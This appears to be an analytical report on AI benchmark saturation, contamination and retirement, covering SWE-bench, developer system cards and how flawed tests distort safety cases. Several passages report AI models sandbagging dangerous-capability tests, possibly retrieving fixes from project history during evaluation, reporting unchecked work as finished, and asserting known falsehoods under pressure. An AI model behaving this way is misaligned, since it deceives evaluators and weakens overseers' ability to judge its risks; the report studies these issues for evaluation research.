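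**Memorisation** is the most natural explanation for success on the narrow tests. A programmer would be unlikely to guess that a new function must be called `get_annotation`, but a model trained on the project's later code could have memorised the name. The notice itself may have contributed, because OpenAI printed several hidden requirements in it and the training data for Opus 5 runs to May 2026, three months after publication. But this could account for only a handful of tasks. Memorisation also doesn't easily explain why scores rose so quickly. The official fixes had been public for years, and earlier models passed far fewer tasks despite presumably having trained on much of the same code. Newer models might memorise more of their training data, or their developers might have used more of the projects' histories, but outsiders cannot check either possibility.

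**Good guesses** are a more plausible explanation for passes on the wide tests. In the SymPy task, a model that studied the whole function might also find and fix the two faults missing from the description. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tends to do this. On FrontierCode, a coding test that penalises unnecessary changes, its score fell at the highest effort settings because it did more than the tasks required. That thoroughness would help it on SWE-bench Verified. But only 26 tasks had wide tests, and seven had other flaws. Even if Opus 5 passed all 33, it must also have passed at least 34 of the 49 tasks with narrow tests, where thoroughness is less useful than knowing the expected name or wording.

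A model might also have **looked up the fix** while it was working. CAIS found that on SWE-bench Pro, a model with a command line could search the project's saved history or download the corrected code from GitHub, so CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses before running its own tests. It said that mini-swe-agent, the harness Vals AI used, allows such searches unless the tester takes precautions. Vals AI ran its tests in isolated environments but does not mention removing the projects' histories, so it is unclear whether models could copy solutions in those tests.

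Finally, **the audit may have been too strict**. OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some of them may be passable. The audit also disagrees with OpenAI's 2024 review, in which three programmers examined each of the 82 tasks and none reported a serious fault. Either those programmers missed many faults, or the 2026 reviewers set a higher standard.

The later review had more people looking for faults, in tasks that a strong model had already failed. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a fair task, the chance of at least one objection would be 27% with three reviewers and 47% with six. OpenAI's second team should have caught many of these mistakes, but it was checking faults that others had reported and may have been inclined to agree.

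The results by difficulty could reflect either remembered solutions or real ability. The benchmark has 45 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers expected to take a programmer more than an hour. GPT-5.2 passed about 17 of them in Vals AI's tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 passed all 45, a better rate than on the easiest tasks. A model that remembered the solutions would be expected to do this, but a model that could really solve about 96% of the tasks at every level would also pass all 45 about one time in six.

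Models probably pass the narrow tests mostly from memory and the wide ones with some help from thoroughness, and some tasks are probably fairer than the audit suggested. Researchers could test the role of memory by finding tasks in which several function names would be equally sensible and counting how often each model chose the original one. A model that remembered the fix would keep choosing that name instead of varying its choice as a guessing model would. OpenAI's notice identifies only a few of the flawed tasks, so outsiders would first need the full list.

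Whatever the explanation, removing the flawed tasks would not make the benchmark useful again for ranking the leading models. Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so even if all 15 were sound, it passed 403 of the 418 sound tasks, or 96.4%. Vals AI was therefore right to call the benchmark saturated.

The same correction gives a different result for February. GPT-5.2 passed 379 tasks in Vals AI's tests. If 31 of those were among the 82 flawed ones, as OpenAI's account suggests, it passed 348 of the 418 sound tasks, and its score would rise from 75.8% to about 83%. The figure is rough because it combines results from two testers, and the model may also have remembered solutions to sound tasks. Still, it suggests that when OpenAI issued its notice, unfair tests were lowering the score more than memorised answers to the flawed tasks were raising it.

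### The replacement fails its own audit

The public section of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified covers only one. As of February, no model had reproduced a complete fix for any of these tasks from memory. In July, however, OpenAI examined the tasks and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

In its July audit, OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the instructions, tests and failed model attempts for every task in the public section, and the filter flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced programmers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the two. The true share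 could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

The audits therefore found flaws in about twice the share of tasks in SWE-bench Pro as in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it replaced, where the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the total. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the July audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The February audit examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most tests of this kind in SWE-bench Verified.

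The distinction also affects the ceiling, because lenient tests raise scores. They were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review and 9.4% according to the programmers. Excluding those tasks, the share whose tests are likely to reject correct work is 23.3% by one count and 24.7% by the other, which would limit a fair score to between 75% and 77%. The best models' scores had already passed that level, climbing from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Anthropic reported the 80.3% score for Claude Mythos 5 in June. As with SWE-bench Verified, either the models knew things that the task descriptions did not contain or some of the supposedly broken tasks could be passed fairly.

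This time OpenAI advised other developers only to "carefully examine results" and did not ask them to stop reporting the scores. Anthropic kept SWE-bench Pro in the first row of its summary tables for Opus 5 (16 days after the retraction) and Fable 5.1 (55 days after). Neither card's section on SWE-bench mentions the audit. The Opus 5 card describes the benchmark as having "reduced public ground-truth leakage", meaning that its solutions were less exposed, but the Fable 5.1 card omits this phrase. By November, the results table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* contained no version of SWE-bench, and its two general coding tests were FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2.

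Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to keep the row while it lasted. In its table for Opus 5, that model scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, against 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic treated another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, differently. It included DeepSWE in the summary table in July but reported it only in the text of the next card, in September, when Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%. DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch to avoid contamination, and GPT-5.6 Sol led Opus 5 on it by 72.7% to 68.8%. Anthropic said that DeepSWE's hidden tests often suited a single reference solution and had rejected valid work.

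That criticism may well be correct, and it shows that writing new tasks does not prevent unfair tests. But OpenAI had reported the same fault in SWE-bench Pro, which stayed at the top of the table without a warning. Anthropic did keep at least one unfavourable comparison in the September table, which shows GPT-5.6 Sol ahead on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. Even so, a reader who relied on developers to point out faulty benchmarks would have heard more about the one on which Anthropic trailed.

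### Whether the notice or saturation ended the reporting

GPQA Diamond, which appears in Anthropic's own documents, offers a rough comparison with SWE-bench Verified. It was also close to its ceiling in the spring of 2026, but OpenAI's notice did not cover it.

| Release | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Summary table | Summary table | Summary table |
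| Claude Fable 5, June | Text only | Summary table | Summary table |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Absent | Text only | Summary table |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Absent | Absent | Summary table |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November (product page) | Absent | Absent | Absent |

All three benchmarks disappeared from the documents, starting with GPQA Diamond, which OpenAI's notice did not cover. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reported 94.1% on GPQA Diamond for Mythos 5, called the test saturated and said it planned to stop reporting it. The same card gives 95.5% for Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic announced no plan in it to drop that benchmark. SWE-bench Verified disappeared one release after GPQA Diamond. If the notice had hastened its removal, one would expect it to have disappeared first.

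This comparison can't rule out an effect. It involves one developer and a few documents, and GPQA Diamond had been near its ceiling for longer. Coding scores are also valuable to a company that sells coding tools, so Anthropic might have kept SWE-bench Verified for another release or two without the notice. OpenAI's withdrawal could have contributed indirectly, because the missing scores for its newest models made the row less useful for comparing competitors. But Anthropic kept the multilingual and multimodal versions of SWE-bench in its tables despite similar gaps, so missing scores were evidently not enough reason to drop a row.

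The incentive to advertise progress explains the timing better than OpenAI's notice does. In April, six weeks after OpenAI's request, Mythos Preview scored 13 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than its predecessor, and leaving out the result would have meant giving up a chance to advertise a large gain. Between June and July, the best Claude score rose by only half a point, and Anthropic removed the benchmark from its summary table when it could no longer show much progress. CAIS explained its switch to SWE-bench Pro by saying that models were approaching the limit of earlier benchmarks, and Vals AI gave saturation as its only reason for moving on.

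The notice may have carried less weight because it came from OpenAI. Anthropic had a reason to discount a competitor's verdict on a test that its own models were leading, and a request from an organisation with no models to sell might have been harder to dismiss. Distrust of OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two companies largely agreed about the contamination. The contents list of Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, published three months before the notice, includes a section on removing test material from training data, and the company later reported signs of memorisation in Mythos Preview. But OpenAI wanted developers to stop reporting the score, while Anthropic screened for memorised solutions and kept publishing the full score.

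## When a saturated or leaked test is offered as evidence of safety

A developer misled by a safety test may release a dangerous model and learn of the mistake only after the model has hurt someone, whereas a buyer who chooses the wrong model because of an inflated coding score will probably find out by using it. When OpenAI retracted its advice on SWE-bench Pro in July, it warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments developers make that a model is safe enough to release. A defect can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the kind of test.

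### Which way each defect errs

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could cause serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is reassuring on safe-behaviour tests, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, tells the truth and treats social groups alike. An inflated score therefore makes a model look more dangerous than it is on the first kind of test, but safer than it is on the second.

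| Defect | Dangerous-capability test | Safe-behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Cannot rule danger out | False reassurance, because the remaining failures lie outside the test |
| Contamination | Score too high: false alarm | Score too high: false reassurance |
| Gaming | Score too low: false reassurance | Score too high: false reassurance |
| Tasks that reject correct answers | Score too low: false reassurance | Score too low: false alarm |
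| Tasks that accept wrong answers | Score too high: false alarm | Score too high: false reassurance |

Gaming usually means raising a score, but a developer that wants a model to look harmless has a reason to lower its score on a dangerous-capability test. A model may also deliberately underperform without the developer intending it, which researchers call sandbagging. Refusals lower the score too, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version that they have not trained to refuse. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that even this version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks, though too rarely to change the conclusions.

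Flawed tasks can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it scores at least 50% on a test, and a model can solve 58% of fair tasks. OpenAI's audit found that 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. If the same share of the developer's test were impossible to pass, the model would score 0.836 × 58%, or 48.5%, which is below the threshold.

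For a leaked refusal test, let L be the share of prompts the model has learned to refuse from the test itself, and r its refusal rate on prompts it has never seen. Then

score = L + (1 − L) × r

If half the prompts have leaked and the model refuses all of those but only 80% of new ones, it scores 90%, so its measured failure rate is 10% instead of 20%.

Even a sound refusal test provides little evidence of safety once models score 100%. If a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would give about 3,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests. Attackers also choose their requests to get past the safeguards, so the failure rate in actual use could be higher.

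### Capability tests that understated the danger

In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model had reached the "Medium" level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. A model that can do software engineering on its own is closer to acting without supervision. Faulty tasks in the benchmark made models look less autonomous than they were, and GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Verified. Part of the increase came from the new version's larger share of easy tasks, but success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if faulty tasks had been lowering them.

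The harness could matter even more than the tasks. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Someone who used the early harness to rule out danger would have missed about nine-tenths of the score the model could reach with the better one.

The tasks had probably leaked as well. On a test of this kind, contamination makes the risk look higher than it is, while faulty tasks make it look lower. Nobody knows whether the two errors are the same size, so a developer cannot assume that the score is a cautious estimate.

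In June, Anthropic reported a bug that had mostly made its models look weaker on a test of how much they can speed up the training of a small language model. The test had been running on different processors, so the results depended partly on which one a run used. When Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware, the speedup rose for seven of the eight models with published results. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 22.33 to 35.52 times. Its system card had also printed the wrong number, 16.53, which is less than half the corrected figure.

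The correction did not push any model past the test's danger threshold, but Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, came close. Anthropic had set the threshold at a speedup of 4, which it equated with four to eight hours of human work. Opus 4's published result was about 3.0, and the corrected result was 3.95.

### When a test can no longer rule danger out

The training test belonged to a set that Anthropic called "rule-out" evaluations. A model that failed them almost certainly lacked the skills to speed up AI research dangerously, but one that passed might still lack other skills that research requires. By June, Mythos 5 had passed the thresholds on all but one of these evaluations. Anthropic stated that the set no longer showed its models to be below the danger level, and reported the scores only for comparison with earlier models.

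In September, 84 days later, Anthropic did not run the set for Claude Mythos 5.1. This also retired the compiler-writing task, the only one that still had room to measure progress. Mythos 5 had passed 85.3% of that task's hardest tests, up from 77.2% for Mythos Preview, and the threshold was 90%. Retiring only the saturated tasks would have kept the compiler task in use for at least one more model.

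Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from automated AI research as low. But according to the September system card, the company was less confident in this rating than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated and partly because it saw early signs that research might be speeding up.

When models become too capable for its tests of known biological weapons, Anthropic treats them as able to help people with basic training make such weapons, and would do so "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". It therefore restricts what they will answer. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses on which human experts average 22.1%. For AI research, Anthropic looked for other evidence and concluded that the model was still below the danger level.

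Both responses are consistent with a rule-out test, which is inconclusive when a model passes it. The biological approach is safer, because the developer has to show that the danger is absent before it relaxes its precautions. But a developer that applied it everywhere would have to restrict many harmless models. If a developer chooses the other approach, its safety claim can be no stronger than the evidence that replaces the test.

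### What replaced the saturated tests

Anthropic gives **everyday use** the most weight in its judgement about AI research. Its staff worked with Mythos 5 before its release and concluded that it was not close to replacing them. To support this, Anthropic examined 886 sessions and published examples of mistakes a competent researcher would avoid. In 41 sessions the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Anthropic gave no comparable error rate for its human researchers, who also make unchecked guesses. In September, it described the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 only in general terms and quoted no examples, so outsiders had less to examine.

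**Harder tasks** are the most direct replacement. Anthropic's internal test, CoBench, gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 fell short. The score could be too low if the grader rejects a correct explanation that differs from the engineers', as the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct code. Anthropic also doubted one comparison, in which Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

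Anthropic uses a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, to check whether progress is accelerating. In June, it put Mythos 5 at 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9, and concluded that progress was steady after a single jump. But the margins of error, roughly 157 to 165 and 156 to 163, largely overlap. The index also has the same defects as its benchmarks. If many of them are near their ceilings, a large improvement in ability will raise the index only slightly, and acceleration could go unnoticed. The statistical method accounts for some of this, but it cannot recover differences that the benchmarks no longer measure.

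Outside testers have had the same problem. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's ability. In comments quoted by Anthropic, METR said it needed more hard tasks to do so. Its conclusion that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks also drew on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic, METR relied mainly on material the company supplied, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

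Staff surveys are quick but subjective. In April, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the average answer was about four times. The company estimated that the pace of its overall progress had less than doubled. METR suspects that the staff overestimated their gains, which would be an error on the cautious side. But the safety judgement depends on the estimate of overall progress, which requires further assumptions about how much individual productivity speeds up a whole company.

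**Expert exercises** are the main replacement in biology. In one exercise for Mythos 5, Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled in using AI and asked them to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams with one. An exercise like this tests whether a model can replace rare expertise much more directly than a multiple-choice score does. But there were only six teams, so a couple of strong participants could have decided the result. In September, with five teams, the specialists did slightly better on average.

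These replacements are mostly more relevant than the old tests but harder for outsiders to check. Another laboratory can try to reproduce a score on a fixed set of tasks, whereas readers have to trust a company's account of how its staff work. Anthropic also removed many of its internal measures of research speed from the public version of the August report because they were sensitive.

### High scores for truthfulness

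Many older tests of safe behaviour also largely track general ability, which is a separate problem from saturation and leaks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of several dozen models, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but others, such as some tests of social bias, did not. On the tests that did, a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one without doing any work on safety.

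A test whose scores correlate closely with capability can still have some value. A model with more knowledge may tell its users fewer falsehoods, which benefits them whatever the reason. But a high score on TruthfulQA doesn't show that the model would tell the truth when it had a reason to lie. Scores on such a test also rise towards the ceiling as models become more capable, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence about the developer's precautions.

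TruthfulQA's questions had leaked too. In *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), Haimes, Wenner and colleagues wrote new questions to match the benchmark's section on misconceptions, and used statistical tests to check that the old and new sets were indistinguishable. Without that check, a drop in scores might mean only that the new questions were harder, as it might with the rebuilt ImageNet test. Some of the 20 models they tested on both sets scored higher on the public questions, by up to 16 percentage points. The typical gap was smaller, but the result is clear evidence that a leaked truthfulness test can make a model look more truthful than it is.

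Both studies are from 2024. Anthropic's system cards for June and September 2026 have no separate section on TruthfulQA, and the company now uses other tests of factual accuracy. On one group of questions, Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from right ones to get a net score. It found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. An ordinary accuracy score would have shown only an improvement.

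### Tests that are still in the system cards

Two public tests of safe behaviour still have their own sections in both cards. One is MASK, a 2025 test of honesty whose lead author was also Ren. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to state something else. Because the test compares the model's statement with that belief, a model does not score higher just by knowing more. Anthropic also included MASK in the April card for Mythos Preview.

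MASK, which tests whether models stay honest under pressure, still seems able to produce results that developers don't welcome. The summary of the September card reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more willing to assert things it knew to be false when it thought doing so would cause little harm.

The other is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which dates from 2021. It asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some questions give enough information to answer, and for others the right answer is that nobody can tell. The questions and answers have been public for about five years, so developers may have trained on them unintentionally. A model could also learn to choose the noncommittal answer when a question looks like one from BBQ, yet still show bias in ordinary conversations. The summaries at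 the front of the June and September cards don't mention BBQ or its age.

Harder tests and tests that change are a better defence against these problems. In February, Anthropic added harder tests of its safeguards to the card for Claude Opus 4.6. By June it was also testing models against attackers who adapted their methods to each model's responses. A model cannot memorise an attack that changes in this way, although the results are harder to compare between models.

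Developers don't always repeat a test's caveats when they cite it in a later card. One of Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests measures how well a model can run a covert influence campaign against simulated people. In the card of 1 September, Anthropic wrote that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored in the range associated with its threshold for harmful manipulation. It classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and involved no real people. Three weeks later, in the summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic placed the new model above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the same test, without mentioning saturation in that sentence.

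The ranking may still be meaningful, since a test can distinguish between models that have all passed its danger threshold. But someone who read only the later summary would not know that the company had recently doubted the test. A lasting status attached to the test's name would have kept that warning visible.

### Where a notice would help most

Anthropic was franker about its dangerous-capability tests than about some of its coding benchmarks. In the June card, it said that its AI research tests could no longer support its safety conclusion, but it did not mention OpenAI's notice about SWE-bench Verified. Incentives may explain the difference, since high coding scores attract customers while high scores on dangerous-capability tests invite restrictions. A developer therefore has little to lose by calling a dangerous-capability test saturated.

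When a test result suggests that a model has become dangerous, its developer may benefit from calling the test saturated, because that gives it a reason to set the result aside. Anthropic had good reasons to doubt its influence-campaign test, since simulated people may be easier to persuade than real ones. But it discounted a result that pointed to danger, and readers can't tell whether it would have treated a reassuring one the same way. Developers could address this suspicion by announcing, before they test a model, what score would count as saturation and what precautions they would then take.

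Notices from outside the developer are therefore likely to help most with tests of safe behaviour. A high score on these tests makes a model look safe, and the usual defects inflate the score, so the developer has the least reason to point them out. Safety sections also have different readers from launch announcements. Regulators, independent testers and specialist critics read them closely, and can cite a public notice as specific grounds for objecting to a claim.

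Outsiders already challenge such claims. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The reviewers could work out which automated tests supported the decision, and when Anthropic introduced the latest one, because the company had named the tests in its system cards.

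A judgement that rests on no particular test is harder to challenge. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He thinks most of the decisions are good and agrees with the one on biological weapons, but he wants to know what result would have changed that decision. He rejects Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below the danger level for AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. In September, one of Anthropic's two grounds for the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 was that there had been no sustained doubling. The central estimate is so close to 2 that the decision depends heavily on how one measures the speedup. A notice about the old tests cannot settle that dispute, but critics can learn from it that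 the dispute is no longer about those tests.

### Withdrawing a test that has no successor

Anthropic has issued at least one notice that closely resembles a formal deprecation. In September, it said it intended to deprecate a test from the biosecurity group SecureBio and would report the results once more for completeness. The test checks whether a model can design pieces of viral DNA that get past DNA manufacturers' screening. Anthropic said the automatic scoring might reject some approaches that would work and accept some that would not, and it doubted that the results were a good guide to whether the designs would function.

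The notice is credible because dropping a reassuring result goes against Anthropic's interest. Of the three automated tests for known biological weapons, this was the only one on which Mythos 5.1 stayed below the level Anthropic considers notable, meeting all the criteria for just one of ten viruses. The practical loss is limited, however, because Anthropic already assumes that the model has this capability and applies safeguards.

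But the notice names no successor, and neither of the other two automated tests is designed specifically to measure evasion of DNA screening. A lasting record of the test would also be useful because its threshold for "high concern" has changed. In June, Anthropic defined it as evading every screening method for at least one virus. In September, the definition required evading every method for all ten viruses, and the section on the test did not explain the change. Once the test no longer appears in the cards, few readers are likely to notice this change.

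Whether to keep a defective test until a better one exists depends on how much information it still provides. Suppose that 10% of models of a certain kind are dangerous. A good test passes 95% of the safe models and 5% of the dangerous ones, so only about 0.6% of the models that pass are dangerous. Now suppose that faulty tasks cause the test to pass half of the dangerous models. The share of passing models that are dangerous rises to about 5.5%. Anyone who still trusts the test underestimates the risk more than ninefold, but someone who knows about the fault still learns something, because a pass lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 5.5%.

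A developer in that position should keep running the test, with a warning, until it has a replacement. But if dangerous models pass as often as safe ones, the result carries no information and the developer should withdraw the test. Either way, the developer should state in the notice which risk the test covered and what, if anything, now measures it. If nothing does, the system card should list the risk as unmeasured, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a good one.

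## Keeping old results comparable after a benchmark is retired

When a developer stops running a test, the series of results ends. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A year later it reported nothing on that test for Claude Fable 5.2, whose general coding scores are on newer benchmarks. Readers therefore have no common test to measure how far the models advanced in between, which is the best argument for keeping old benchmarks in use.

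A saturated or leaked test can't show how far the newest models have advanced, so running it forever won't keep results comparable. Maintainers can instead keep strict version numbers, limit old scores to legacy use, run models on both the old and new tests for a while, and calculate a link between the two sets of scores.

### Versions and harnesses

A benchmark's version number should cover the harness as well as the tasks, so that readers can tell whether two scores were produced in the same way. On 12 February 2026, eleven days before OpenAI's notice, Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified, the computing environments, and the limits on how much text a model could read and write. Scores rose significantly, even though the tasks stayed the same. Epoch AI named the new setup version 2.0.0, and its default chart now shows only results from that version onwards. Mixing the two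 setups in one chart would have made gains from the upgrade look like progress in AI.

Epoch AI made smaller changes over the following month and numbered them 2.0.1 to 2.0.3 because it did not expect them to affect existing scores. Readers can therefore tell from the first digit whether two results are comparable. Artificial Analysis also puts version numbers in the names of its benchmarks, as in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

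When a new version replaces a benchmark, someone has to rerun the old models, and those that nobody reruns disappear from the chart. For recent models the cost is modest. Vals AI lists what each model cost per task on SWE-bench Verified, from about one cent to $4, so a full run of 500 tasks costs between roughly $5 and $2,000. Rerunning all 83 results with a listed cost would take about $30,000. A large developer could easily afford that, but a university group might not be able to. If a developer has withdrawn an old model altogether, it can't be rerun at any price.

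Testers also differ in how many tasks they use. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 because the others do not work reliably on its systems. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect on scores can be small. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

How testers run the models matters much more. The table compares Anthropic's own SWE-bench Verified scores with those from Vals AI. The first two Anthropic figures come from Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*.

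| Tester | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.8% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Vals AI | 78.2% | 82.0% | 88.6% |

Anthropic's and Vals AI's scores for Opus 4.7 differ by 5.6 points, or 28 tasks. The two series also show the larger gain at different times. Anthropic's scores rise by 6.8 points and then 1.0, while Vals AI's rise by 3.8 and then 6.6. Both series could be right, but combining a score from one with a score from the other would give a misleading trend.

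A model's score can vary with the harness even when one organisation runs the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI scored GPT-5.5 at 82.6% with its own simple harness, but at 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 76.2% with a tool from the company Factory. Comparisons on the benchmark were therefore only partly reliable before anyone proposed to retire it, and the continuity that some people want to keep it for is weaker than it appears.

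A short note can replace a version number where a table has no room for one. In its launch announcement for Opus 4.7, Anthropic warned that it had run SWE-bench Multimodal, a version with images, on an internal setup, and that the scores were not directly comparable with the public leaderboard. It later added a dated note that it had updated a chart with revised scores on another test.

Versioning is useful under all three views, but supporters of a formal status need it most, because a label has to refer to an exact version. Versioning prevents false comparisons, but it doesn't let readers compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with one tested only on the new one.

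### Legacy use for old scores

Under a legacy-use status like NIST's, people could keep citing a benchmark's old scores, with a date and a label, but could not add new ones. A citation could read "80.9% on SWE-bench Verified (developer's own test, November 2025; benchmark deprecated February 2026)". Readers would then know to compare the score with other results from 2025, not with recent ones.

The date is the most important part of the label. *Deprecating Benchmarks* suggests that if a report gives no version number and the developer tested the model before the benchmark changed, readers should assume the test used the earlier version. That is sensible for old reports, but readers can't assume that a test run after the change used the new version, because a tester may keep using an old copy for months. Later reports therefore have to state the version.

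The label for a leaked benchmark should also give the date of the leak, but SWE-bench Verified has no such date. The software projects had published their fixes before anyone turned them into a benchmark, so any model, however old, may have seen some of them. The label would therefore have to include a warning of possible contamination for every score, including the earliest.

Allowing legacy use of a formally deprecated benchmark answers the objection that deprecation throws away history. It is less helpful to people who test small models, because they want to add new results. A complete ban on new scores also requires someone who can refuse them, such as a leaderboard operator, so it should be grouped with binding rules.

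Maintainers can also close the old benchmark to all new models too soon. If they do so on the day they announce its successor, no later model will be tested on both, and the only way to connect the two series of scores will be to run older models on the new benchmark.

### An overlap period

A transition period like SPEC's, in which companies had to submit results from both processor benchmarks for 12 weeks, would avoid this problem. Each AI model released during the overlap would have a score on both tests.

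Testers can also create an overlap by running older models on the new test. This is the better choice if the old test has already saturated or leaked, because its earlier scores may still be informative. It works only if the older models are still available and don't all score close to zero on the new test. Models that score in the middle range on both tests are the most useful. They should come from several developers, because a single developer's models would distort the comparison if their training data contained the old answers or if they were unusually good at one kind of task.

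After OpenAI asked developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, Anthropic kept publishing them alongside SWE-bench Pro scores. As an unplanned result, several models have scores on both benchmarks, which they would lack if Anthropic had complied immediately. OpenAI's notice would have been better if it had asked developers to report both scores one last time before dropping SWE-bench Verified.

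Independent testers could run models on both the old and new benchmarks during a transition period without anyone's permission. Developers are less likely to do this voluntarily, since a company with a weak result on the new benchmark would prefer to report only the old one. This is a good case for a binding rule, which would require one extra test run per model for a limited time and still leave the developer free to publish the score it prefers.

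### Linking scores through shared models

Once some models have taken both tests, the scores can go on a common scale. The usual method assumes that each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and that the score depends on the difference between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. As capability rises further, the score follows an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100%. The slope, a, is large for a benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them. A benchmark with a mix of easy and hard tasks has a smaller slope and stays informative for longer.

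Suppose model 1 is old and took only test A, model 3 is new and took only test B, and model 2 took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, both tests have a slope of 1.

| | Old test A | New test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | Not tested |
| Model 2 | 90% | 40% |
| Model 3 | Not tested | 60% |

With equal slopes, the ratio between two models' odds of success (the share of tasks passed divided by the share failed) is the same on both tests. On test B, model 2's odds are 40/60, or 0.67, and model 3's are 60/40, or 1.5, which is 2.25 times as high. On test A, model 2's odds are 90/10, or 9, so model 3's should be 9 × 2.25, or about 20, which corresponds to a score of about 95%. Readers can compare this estimate with model 1's 70%, although models 1 and 3 never took the same test.

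Now suppose that test A had leaked to model 2, which would otherwise have scored 80%. Model 2's true odds would be 4, so model 3's would be 4 × 2.25, or 9, which corresponds to a score of 90% on test A. The distance between models 1 and 3 on the capability scale would shrink from 2.16 units to 1.35. The leak therefore made the progress from model 1 to model 3 look 60% larger than it was, even though it affected neither model.

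Using several linking models reduces this risk. If model 2 were one of five, and the other four had not seen the answers, the average of the five would give model 3 a score of about 91%, close to the correct 90%. Using the median instead would remove the outlier's effect. Leaks damage the link, as they do rankings, only when they help some models more than others. A leak that helps every model equally just makes the old test look easier than it was.

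Real benchmarks have different slopes, so one model with scores on both tests isn't enough to link them. Two models determine the relationship, and any others show whether it holds. The SWE-bench scores allow a rough trial, because Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 have scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI reported 58.6% for GPT-5.5 on Pro but no score on Verified.

| | SWE-bench Pro, as reported | Verified, Anthropic's scores | Verified, Vals AI's scores |
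|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 83% (estimate) | 71% (estimate) |

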